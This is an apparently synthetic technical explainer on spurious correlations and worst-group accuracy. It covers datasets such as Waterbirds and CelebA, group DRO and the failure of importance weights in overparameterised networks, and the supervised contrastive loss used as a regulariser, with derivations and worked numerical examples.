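# Supervised contrastive loss as a regulariser against spurious correlations, and its cosine-similarity form

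## Spurious correlations, worst-group accuracy and the two training tools

A spurious correlation links a feature of the input to the correct label in the training data, even though the feature does not determine the label. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a classifier can get most of them right by recognising the grass. It then fails on a cow standing on sand. Errors are concentrated in the kinds of example that break the pattern, and because those are usually rare, overall accuracy can still be high. One common remedy gives the rare kinds of example more influence in training. Another shapes the network's internal representations so that examples with the same label lie close together. Some methods combine the two.

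The standard test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A standard image network with ordinary training reached 97.0% accuracy on average and 63.7% on its worst combination of bird and background. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, repeated the experiment and got 97.3% and 62.6%.

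The 97% average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training set. The test set has different proportions because Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so that there would be enough rare images to measure accuracy on them. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (about 1.2%) show a waterbird on land, so a model could misclassify every such bird and lose little more than one point of average accuracy.

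### Groups and losses

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the label and $a$ for the spurious attribute, the feature that goes with the label in training without determining it. In Waterbirds $a$ is the background. A group is the set of all examples with the same pair $(y, a)$, so Waterbirds has four groups. Let $\ell$ be the loss on a single example, $\theta$ the parameters of the model, $P_g$ the distribution of examples within group $g$, and $p_g$ the share of that group in the training distribution. The loss on one group is

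$$L_g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

and the average loss and the worst-group loss are

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \sum_g p_g\, L_g(\theta), \qquad L_{\text{wg}}(\theta) = \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a classifier, minimises $L_{\text{avg}}$ as estimated on the training set, so each group's weight is proportional to its size. The worst-group loss does not depend on group size. The corresponding accuracy measure, which most papers in this field report first, is worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

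It is tempting to think of an ERM model that looks at the background as having made a mistake. By the standard of its own objective it has not. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, a benchmark of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, describe an input as a set of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which really do indicate the label, together with attributes $a$. Bayes' theorem then gives

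$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

The middle factor represents the effect of the background. In the Waterbirds training set, a water background is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely behind a waterbird as behind a landbird, so it multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 19. A model that fitted the training distribution perfectly would use this evidence whenever the bird itself was hard to make out. In the balanced test set, a water background is equally likely behind either kind of bird, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

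### The datasets that recur

Most experiments on this subject use one or more of five datasets. The table gives ERM results from Zhang and colleagues, except those for Camelyon17, which come from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks in which the test data differ from the training data.

| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Training examples | ERM, average | ERM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
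| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 4,795 | 97.3% | 62.6% |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | 94.9% | 47.7% |
| Colored MNIST | digit pair (five classes) | colour | about 48,000 | 20.1% | 0.0% |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | identity mentioned | 269,038 | 92.1% | 58.6% |
| Camelyon17 | tumour or not | hospital | 302,436 | 70.3% | none defined |

CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, usually used to predict whether the person has blond hair. The training set has 1,387 blond men, 22,880 blond women, 66,874 men who are not blond and 71,629 women who are not blond. About 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond, so being male is strong evidence against blond hair, while being female is only weak evidence either way. A model that answered "not blond" for every man would misclassify only the blond men among them, who make up less than 1% of the training images.

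Colored MNIST is the hardest of the five datasets. Zhang and colleagues sort handwritten digits into five classes (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), give each class its own colour, and apply that colour to 99.5% of its training images. The other 0.5%, some 240 images, are spread over twenty groups. At test time the colours are random. An ERM model gets 20.1% right on average, about what a classifier would score on five classes if it used only colour.

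CivilComments is a set of comments on online articles, each labelled toxic or non-toxic. The attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Pairing each identity with each label gives 16 groups. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and a comment that mentions none belongs to no group. The share of toxic comments ranges from 9.1% among those that mention Christians to 31.4% among those that mention Black people.

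CivilComments may not mainly measure spurious correlation. In the baseline runs of *WILDS*, ERM reached 56.0% accuracy on the worst group, and sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often raised that to 69.2% without using the identity labels. So a large part of ERM's shortfall on the worst group comes from the rarity of toxic comments. Yang and colleagues accordingly class the dataset as having class imbalance and attribute imbalance, and do not mark it as having a spurious correlation.

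Camelyon17 is a tumour-detection task on small patches of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation set, and a fifth the test set. The benchmark's designers chose the fifth because its patches looked the most distinctive. Since the test hospital is absent from training, there is no small group to upweight, and the score is average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy. Camelyon17 can therefore test a contrastive loss on its own, without reweighting. ERM gets 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on the fifth hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten runs. With that much variation, a difference of two or three points between methods means little.

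### Reweighting groups and pulling embeddings together

Group reweighting replaces the shares $p_g$ in the average loss with other weights. The simplest choice is to weight each example by the inverse of its group's frequency. Drawing every group equally often during training has the same effect. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as one landbird on land (the largest group, with 3,498 images). Sagawa and colleagues sampled the groups equally, tuned the regularisation and the stopping point, and raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0%, while average accuracy fell by about two points. Their own method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), keeps shifting weight during training towards the groups with the highest current loss, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%.

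Reweighting changes how much each classification error counts, but it does not directly constrain the embedding, the vector by which the network represents an input before its last layer turns that vector into a class. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) proposed a loss that acts on the embeddings, usually called SupCon. It takes each example in a training batch as the anchor. The other examples with the same label are the anchor's positives, and the examples with different labels are its negatives. The loss is low when the anchor's embedding is more similar to those of its positives than to those of its negatives, where similarity normally means the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Khosla and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary image benchmarks and did not consider groups. Only the label determines which examples are positives, so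 for a gull over the sea, a gull in a bamboo forest is as good a positive as another gull over the sea.

Putting the two together gives an objective of this form:

> total loss = group-weighted classification loss + coefficient × supervised contrastive loss

Kutsuna (2023), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts*, trains CelebA models on this sum, with group DRO as the classification loss and a coefficient of 1 on the contrastive loss. A shared network feeds two smaller output modules, one that predicts the label and one that produces the embeddings for the contrastive loss. Zhang and colleagues weight the contrastive loss by $\lambda$ and the classification loss by $1-\lambda$, so $\lambda = 0.8$ corresponds to a coefficient of 4. Their classification loss has no group weights, and they use the group information to choose positives and negatives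 instead.

Comparing reweighting plus the contrastive loss with reweighting alone shows what the contrastive loss adds to a model that group weights have already improved. A comparison with ERM would also include the effect of the weights, which account for most of the improvement on Waterbirds. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, a well-tuned group DRO model leaves 8.6 points of worst-group accuracy to gain on Waterbirds and 11.1 on CelebA, and some of the remaining errors may be on images that are hard for any classifier. The room for improvement is much larger when group DRO is poorly tuned, so the strength of the baseline matters a good deal in what follows.

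### Who needs group labels, and when

The combined objective requires group labels for training, because it weights each example by its group. For Waterbirds, this means recording the background of every training image. The finished model doesn't need these labels, since it predicts from the image alone. Methods differ in how much group information they require, so a fair comparison must be limited to methods with similar access. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts its baselines into three tiers on this basis.

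Group DRO, inverse-frequency weights and any contrastive method built on either need group labels for the whole training set, but the labels need not be exact. Sagawa and colleagues ran group DRO on CelebA with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, and added four attributes of no special relevance, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the true attribute and 37.8% for ERM under the same strong regularisation.

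A second tier of methods uses group labels only on the validation set, which is usually far smaller than the training set. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ERM model, finds the training examples it misclassifies, and trains again with those examples repeated. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) also starts from an ERM model and infers groups from its behaviour. Correct-N-Contrast, the method of Zhang and colleagues, chooses contrastive pairs by using the ERM model's predictions as a proxy for the spurious attribute. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a network on a validation set with balanced groups.

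ERM and GEORGE need no group labels. GEORGE clusters the embeddings of an ERM model, then runs group DRO with the clusters as the groups. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also avoids group labels, citing the cost and labour of collecting them. It uses the model's uncertainty to detect reliance on spurious features.

*SpurCon* (2026), a weighted form of supervised contrastive learning aimed at medical images, needs only ten hand-labelled examples per group, from which it estimates the spurious attribute of all the others. For Waterbirds that comes to 40 labelled images. Finding them probably takes somewhat more work than labelling them, because only one waterbird in twenty has a land background, so an annotator choosing images at random would have to look through about 200 waterbirds to find ten. The method still beat its baseline when 20%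 of the hand-made labels were wrong.

The "validation only" and "none" tiers are less distinct than they look, because every method has settings to tune and someone must choose which of the resulting models to keep. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that all the methods it compares rely on group information for that final choice. Zhang and colleagues likewise chose the models they reported by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Such a set is unusually helpful on Waterbirds, where its 1,199 images have a balanced mix of backgrounds. A random sample of the training data of that size would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

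Selecting models by their accuracy on the worst class requires only the ordinary labels. Yang and colleagues, who trained more than 10,000 models for their benchmark, found that this works surprisingly well even when the validation set has no group annotations.

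## Why group reweighting needs a regulariser

Group weights affect a network only through its training loss. A large network can bring that loss close to zero on every training example, including those from minority groups, and weighting a loss near zero has almost no effect. Experiments between 2018 and 2020 showed this problem and suggested that combining group weights with a regulariser can fix it. A regulariser is a penalty or training rule that stops the network from fitting its training data too closely.

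### Fixed and moving group weights

Let $\hat p_g$ be the share of training examples in group $g$ and $\hat L_g$ the average training loss on that group. Inverse-share reweighting minimises

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\frac{1}{\hat p_g}\,\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right] = \sum_g \hat p_g\cdot\frac{1}{\hat p_g}\,\hat L_g = \sum_g \hat L_g .$$

The shares cancel, so all groups contribute equally. These weights stay fixed even if one group is much harder than the others, which can lower worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues also tested MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are spuriously correlated with contradiction. Sampling the groups equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group. Group DRO reached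 77.7%.

Group DRO treats the group weights $q_g$ as variables. They are non-negative and sum to 1, and training solves

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g \hat L_g(\theta).$$

The inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so this is the worst-group loss in another form. Jumping to the worst group at every step makes training unstable, however. The algorithm instead shifts weight gradually, by the rule set out in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026):

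$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta \hat L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta \hat L_{g'}}},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. After each update of $q$, the network takes an ordinary gradient step on the newly weighted loss, and the two steps alternate until training ends.

Here is one update with invented losses, equal starting weights and $\eta = 0.5$:

| Group | Loss | Old weight | Multiplier $e^{\eta \hat L_g}$ | New weight |
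|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| Landbird on water | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 0.21 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.19 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.0 | 0.25 | 2.72 | 0.43 |

If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise the last weight to 0.63. In practice, the gradient steps between updates should lower the loss on waterbirds on land, so the weight grows more slowly.

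Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the parameters, some fixed set of group weights yields the same model as group DRO. They also give a counterexample for non-convex losses, which neural networks have.

### What happens once the network fits everything

If training continues until each loss in the table is a thousandth of its former size, the same update moves the weight on waterbirds on land only from 0.25 to 0.2502. The gradient steps on the network also shrink. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the logits is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For a waterbird on land with $p = 0.9999$, $1-p$ is 0.0001. Multiplying this by 62, the weight ratio on Waterbirds, gives 0.0062, which is still less than the 0.01 for an unweighted image with $p = 0.99$.

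One might reply that a small loss is not zero, and that a long enough training run would let the weights have their way. For linear classifiers the opposite is true. If a classifier separates the training data, it can always lower its loss further by scaling up its parameters. Write $\|\theta\|$ for their overall size and $m$ for an example's distance from the decision boundary. The loss on a well-fitted example with weight $w$ is then roughly

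$$w\,e^{-\|\theta\| m} = e^{-\|\theta\|\left(m - \frac{\log w}{\|\theta\|}\right)}.$$

Upweighting an example has the same effect as moving it closer to the boundary by $\log w / \|\theta\|$. For $w = 62$, this shift is 0.41 when $\|\theta\| = 10$ and 0.004 when $\|\theta\| = 1000$. As the parameters grow, the shift disappears and the boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. This position, the maximum-margin solution, depends only on where the examples lie. A penalty on large parameters might help because it keeps $\|\theta\|$ from growing and so preserves the shift.

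Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary deep networks behave the same way. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images a network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set) they had no clear effect. Networks with different weights, each represented by the majority vote of nine runs, agreed on a test image's label 82% of the time on average, while runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases.

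A penalty on the squared size of the parameters restored some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not penalise large parameters, restored none. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained formally why the effect fades. *Importance Tempering* (2022) cites a proof that weights that change during training also fail to improve on ERM when models are overparameterised, meaning large enough to fit all their training data.

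### The 2019 experiments on group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues found the same problem with groups. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network, ResNet50, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI, and compared ERM with group DRO in three regimes. In the first, they used standard settings and trained until the network fitted the data. In the second, they also trained for a long time, but raised $\lambda$ in the weight decay penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ on the parameters from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. In the third, they used the standard penalty and stopped early, after one epoch for the image networks and three for BERT. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

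| Regime | Dataset | ERM, training | Group DRO, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong weight decay | CelebA | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
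| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

CelebA shows this most clearly. Under standard settings, ERM and group DRO both classified the blond men in the training set almost perfectly but got only 41.1% on the worst test group. This failure did not show in the training loss, so group DRO could not correct for it. With strong weight decay, the network could no longer fit every training example, so it mattered which ones it fit poorly. ERM sacrificed accuracy on the small groups, which group DRO avoided.

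Under standard settings, group DRO was already 16.9 points ahead on Waterbirds, so Sagawa and colleagues' description of the two methods as performing similarly is too strong for that dataset. Perhaps the group weights influenced the network before it had fitted the data, and some of that effect lasted. Regularisation added 8 or 9 points to group DRO on Waterbirds, compared with about 46 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI.

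The paper's headline gain of 10 to 40 points is the improvement of group DRO over ERM. With both methods tuned, the gains were 11 points on MultiNLI, 28 on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. The gaps within the regularised rows of the table are often much larger, partly because the same regularisation made ERM worse. The form of the regulariser also mattered, since stronger weight decay did not help BERT on MultiNLI and only early stopping did.

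Weight decay also left a larger gap between training and test accuracy on small groups than on large ones. On Waterbirds, the regularised group DRO model's accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training on the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss on waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss on landbirds on land, so the rare group keeps the highest adjusted loss for longer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and by 1.1 points on CelebA.

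### Why a larger model can do worse on minority groups

The vanishing loss explains why group weights stop working, but not why the network relies on the background when one that relied on the bird could fit the training set just as well. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by varying model size while always using inverse-share weights.

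On CelebA, the narrowest version of a small image network misclassified 25.6% of the worst test group. The widest versions, which made no training errors, misclassified more than 60% of that group, although their average error was lower. The Waterbirds experiment used simple classifiers fitted to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of a pretrained network's features. The classifier with 90 combinations had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, while every classifier that fitted the training data perfectly had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

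Their explanation is based on memorisation, which means fitting a training example using details that don't help with any other example. Suppose that, out of 1,000 training images, 50 have the "wrong" background and 160 show the bird too unclearly to classify. To reach zero training error, a model must memorise 50 images if it relies on the background, or 160 if it relies on the bird. If training favours the solution that needs less memorisation, it will favour the background.

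In a simplified linear model, this preference follows from the mathematics. Each input has one core feature, one spurious feature and a large number of pure noise features that the model can use to memorise. Among all the solutions that fit the data, unregularised training with or without group weights approaches the one with the smallest parameters (in the sense of $\|w\|^2$), given a fixed margin. Memorising an example costs a roughly constant amount of $\|w\|^2$. There is a solution based on the spurious feature whose cost grows with the number of minority examples, $n_{\min}$, whereas every solution based on the core feature alone has a cost that grows with the size $n$ of the whole training set:

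$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}.$$

Here the $\gamma$s are constants and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ measures the size of the noise features. When minority examples are rare enough, the spurious solution has the smaller norm. The formal theorem requires at least 99.95% of examples to be in the majority groups. A sufficiently large model then misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group, whereas a model without noise features can keep that error below a quarter.

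The argument holds only if the minority group is small and the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature. In simulations with 3,000 examples, larger models did worse on the worst group only when both conditions held strongly enough. When the groups were the same size, larger models did better.

This suggests discarding majority examples instead of reweighting them. Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest leaves only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, but unlike reweighting, it changes what the model has to memorise. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model. Subsampling is therefore an alternative to a regulariser, but a regulariser lets the model train on all the data while the group weights still have an effect.

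### What still holds with pretrained models

The networks of 2019 were already pretrained, so pretraining alone did not solve the problem. Later tuning also supported the need for strong weight decay. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained more than 5,000 models from pretrained image networks. For both group DRO and equal group sampling, the best weight decay was 1 on five of six datasets, 10,000 times the usual value. On the sixth, SpuCoAnimals, they searched no higher than 0.01. PDE, which starts with a small group-balanced subset and gradually adds the remaining data, did well with much weaker weight decay, reaching 90.3% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds with a coefficient of 0.01. This fits the earlier finding about subsampling.

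Group DRO's advantage over simpler balancing has held up less well. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, equal sampling beat group DRO by 88.1% to 85.7% on Waterbirds and by 69.9% to 65.5% on a 16-group dataset. Group DRO was ahead on only two of the six datasets, CelebA and a variant of the 16-group dataset, by less than a percentage point each time. Results depended heavily on tuning. Across the datasets, the worst settings within the recommended ranges reached at most 30% of the best settings' worst-group accuracy.

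The timing of group DRO also matters. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied it to classifiers that had already learned a spurious feature. The training losses were minimal from the start, so the group weights barely changed. To avoid starting too early, the method in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* holds the group weights equal for the first epochs, on the grounds that group DRO is very sensitive at that stage to the random starting point and to noisy minority examples.

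There is less evidence from large language models. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to label messages between patients and clinicians. Standard group DRO lowered the three smaller models' scores on the main labels by an average of 1.9 points. With their proposed variant of group DRO, raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the validation loss on all nine groups. The groups are kinds of message and involve no spurious attribute, so these results are more relevant to the stability of group DRO and the use of weight decay than to spurious correlations.

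### Weight decay and penalties on embeddings

A regulariser for group weights must leave enough training loss on the minority examples for the weights to act on, make memorising those examples harder than learning a feature that works for the whole group, or both. Strong weight decay does some of both, but it doesn't distinguish between features. The gradient of $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ with respect to a parameter $\theta_j$ is $2\lambda\theta_j$, so the penalty shrinks every parameter in proportion to its size, whether the parameter helps to detect a beak or water. Only the group-weighted loss pushes the model towards using the beak. Without group weights, the same penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%.

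Byrd and Lipton had a related objection. If the effect of the group weights depends on the weight decay coefficient, then knowing exactly how much each group should count isn't enough to decide how to train the model, because the problem doesn't determine the coefficient.

A penalty on embeddings can treat different features differently. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* offers an explicit example, a method called SCER. It computes the mean embedding of each group. The difference between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, averaged with the corresponding difference for landbirds, gives a spurious direction $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$. The difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background, averaged over backgrounds, gives a core direction $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. Let $c_{\text{spur}}$ and $c_{\text{core}}$ measure how closely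 the final classification layer aligns with each. The training objective is

$$L_{\text{wg}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}}\, c_{\text{spur}}\|\Delta_{\text{spur}}\| - \lambda_{\text{core}}\, c_{\text{core}}\|\Delta_{\text{core}}\|,$$

where $L_{\text{wg}}$ is the worst-group classification loss and the norms take account of how much the embeddings vary in each direction. Under the paper's assumptions, the worst-group error is typically

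$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac12 c_{\text{spur}}\|\Delta_{\text{spur}}\| - \tfrac12 c_{\text{core}}\|\Delta_{\text{core}}\|\right),$$

with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. If the spurious product is 1 and the core product is 2, the error is 31%. Removing the spurious part brings it down to 16%. Halving both, as a penalty that shrinks everything alike might do, raises it to 40%.

SCER's reported accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds was 91.2%, compared with 78.6% for group DRO. That baseline is weak, since tuned group DRO had reached 91.4% in 2019. On the other three image datasets in the comparison, SCER led group DRO by 0.5 to 2.4 points.

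Another argument for penalising embeddings is that group weights may correct a network's predictions while its embeddings still carry the spurious attribute. *BiasFlow* (2026) stresses that high worst-group accuracy does not guarantee that the embeddings have become insensitive to the attribute. It is less clear whether retaining the attribute hurts accuracy, because a final layer that ignores it can still do well.

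A penalty on embeddings does not automatically avoid the problem that makes group weights fail, because it is also computed on training examples. A network large enough to memorise the labels of 56 waterbirds on land may also be able to memorise where to place their embeddings, and still embed a new waterbird on land among the landbirds.

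## How the contrastive loss and the group weights combine

Group weights have little effect once the classification loss is close to zero, but the supervised contrastive loss can stay large for the same images because it depends on where their embeddings lie relative to those of other images. A network may label a waterbird on land correctly and still embed it far from most waterbirds. How strongly the contrastive loss moves that embedding depends on the loss formula, which layers the loss reaches, and how often a training batch pairs the image with waterbirds on water.

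### The loss for one anchor

Let $z_i$ be the embedding of example $i$, scaled to length 1, so that the dot product $z_i\cdot z_j$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Khosla and colleagues define the loss for anchor $i$ as

$$L_{\text{con},i} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}.$$

Here $P(i)$ is the set of positives, the other examples in the batch with the anchor's label, and $|P(i)|$ is their number. The sum in the denominator runs over every example in the batch except the anchor. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the exponentials separate close pairs from distant ones. The fraction inside the logarithm, which we call $\pi_{ij}$, is example $j$'s share of the anchor's total similarity to the batch. The loss is low when the positives together have nearly all of that total.

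Khosla and colleagues put two randomly altered copies of each image into the batch, so every anchor has at least one positive, the other copy of the same image.

Take a waterbird on water as the anchor, with two positives, two negatives, invented similarities and $\tau = 0.5$:

| Other example | Role | Cosine | $\exp(\text{cosine}/\tau)$ | Share $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | positive | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.537 |
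| Waterbird on land | positive | 0.3 | 1.82 | 0.162 |
| Landbird on water | negative | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.241 |
| Landbird on land | negative | −0.2 | 0.67 | 0.060 |

The loss is the average of $-\log 0.537 = 0.62$ and $-\log 0.162 = 1.82$, which is 1.22. Most of it comes from the waterbird on land. If that bird were as close to the anchor as the other waterbird, the loss would fall to 0.94. It could not fall below $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$, because the best case is for the two positives to have half of the total each.

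### Which examples pull hardest

The logarithm of the fraction splits into two parts, so the loss is also

$$L_{\text{con},i} = \log\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau) \;-\; \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{\tau}.$$

Differentiating with respect to $z_i$, with $N(i)$ for the set of negatives, gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{con},i}}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left[\sum_{j\in P(i)}\left(\pi_{ij}-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\right)z_j + \sum_{k\in N(i)}\pi_{ik}\,z_k\right].$$

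Gradient descent moves $z_i$ against this vector. A positive attracts the anchor when its share is below $1/|P(i)|$, and the attraction grows as the share shrinks. A negative repels the anchor in proportion to its share, so close negatives repel it most.

One more factor comes from the scaling to length 1. The network outputs a vector $w_i$ of any length, and $z_i = w_i/\|w_i\|$. Only the part of a pull at right angles to $z_i$ can turn the embedding, and for an example with cosine $s$ that part has length $\sqrt{1-s^2}$. An example that already points the same way as the anchor therefore contributes almost nothing. Khosla and colleagues show that the pull of each example on $w_i$ is the product of the two factors, divided by $\tau\|w_i\|$. For the anchor above:

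| Other example | Coefficient | $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ | Size of pull or push | Effect on the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.037 | 0.44 | 0.016 | weak push |
| Waterbird on land | −0.338 | 0.95 | 0.323 | strong pull |
| Landbird on water | 0.241 | 0.87 | 0.209 | strong push |
| Landbird on land | 0.060 | 0.98 | 0.058 | weak push |

The waterbird on land has about 20 times the effect of the waterbird on water, and the landbird on water pushes 3.6 times as hard as the landbird on land. The background is misleading in the two stronger comparisons. The loss is not given the background, so this pattern arises only because the invented embeddings partly reflect it, as an ERM model's would. Older contrastive losses, such as the triplet loss, which uses one positive and one negative, usually need a separate search for difficult examples.

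The weak push away from the closest positive looks like a mistake, since the two birds share a label. Feeney and Hughes (2023), in *SINCERE*, trace this push to the denominator, which contains the other positives as well as the negatives. Once a positive's share of the denominator exceeds $1/|P(i)|$, the loss pushes it away. Their own loss keeps only one positive at a time in the denominator. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, comparing each image's cosine similarity to the nearest image of its own class and to the nearest image of another class. The gap between the two medians widened from 0.27 to 0.85. Ordinary classification accuracy did not change significantly, but the embeddings transferred better to new datasets.

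Kutsuna also leaves the other positives out of the denominator. Both waterbirds in the example then attract the anchor, with pulls of 0.078 and 0.310, so the distant one still pulls about four times as hard. Results from that version may not carry over exactly to the original formula.

The position of the logarithm matters more. When Khosla and colleagues averaged over the positives before taking the logarithm instead of after, accuracy on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, was 67.4% rather than 78.7%. With that version, the waterbird on water would pull harder than the waterbird on land (0.101 against 0.066), but to break a spurious correlation, the waterbird on land should pull harder.

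### One batch through the network

With group DRO as the classification loss, the joint objective for a batch $B$ is

$$L = \sum_g q_g \hat L_g + \frac{\beta}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B} L_{\text{con},i},$$

where $q_g$ are the moving group weights and $\beta$ is the coefficient on the contrastive loss. In Kutsuna's CelebA models, the network that both losses share, called the backbone, is an 18-layer image network. The classification head is a single linear layer, and the projection head has three layers.

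Suppose that a batch has 128 photographs, 32 from each group. The backbone turns each photograph into a vector $h_i$. The classification head turns $h_i$ into scores for "blond" and "not blond", from which the training code computes the average loss in each group, updates the group weights and forms the weighted sum. The projection head turns the same $h_i$ into a second vector, which the code scales to length 1 and compares with the others in the contrastive loss. The two losses are then added, and one backward pass computes the gradients. Each head receives a gradient only from its own loss, while the backbone receives both:

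$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \frac{q_g}{n_g}\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h_i} + \frac{\beta}{|B|}\sum_{k\in B}\frac{\partial L_{\text{con},k}}{\partial h_i}.$$

In this formula, $n_g$ is the number of batch examples in the photograph's group. The sum runs over $k$ because each photograph also serves as a positive or negative for other anchors. One optimiser step then updates all three parts.

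When the network already classifies a blond man confidently but embeds him far from other blond people, the left-hand term is close to zero and almost all of the gradient comes from the right-hand term.

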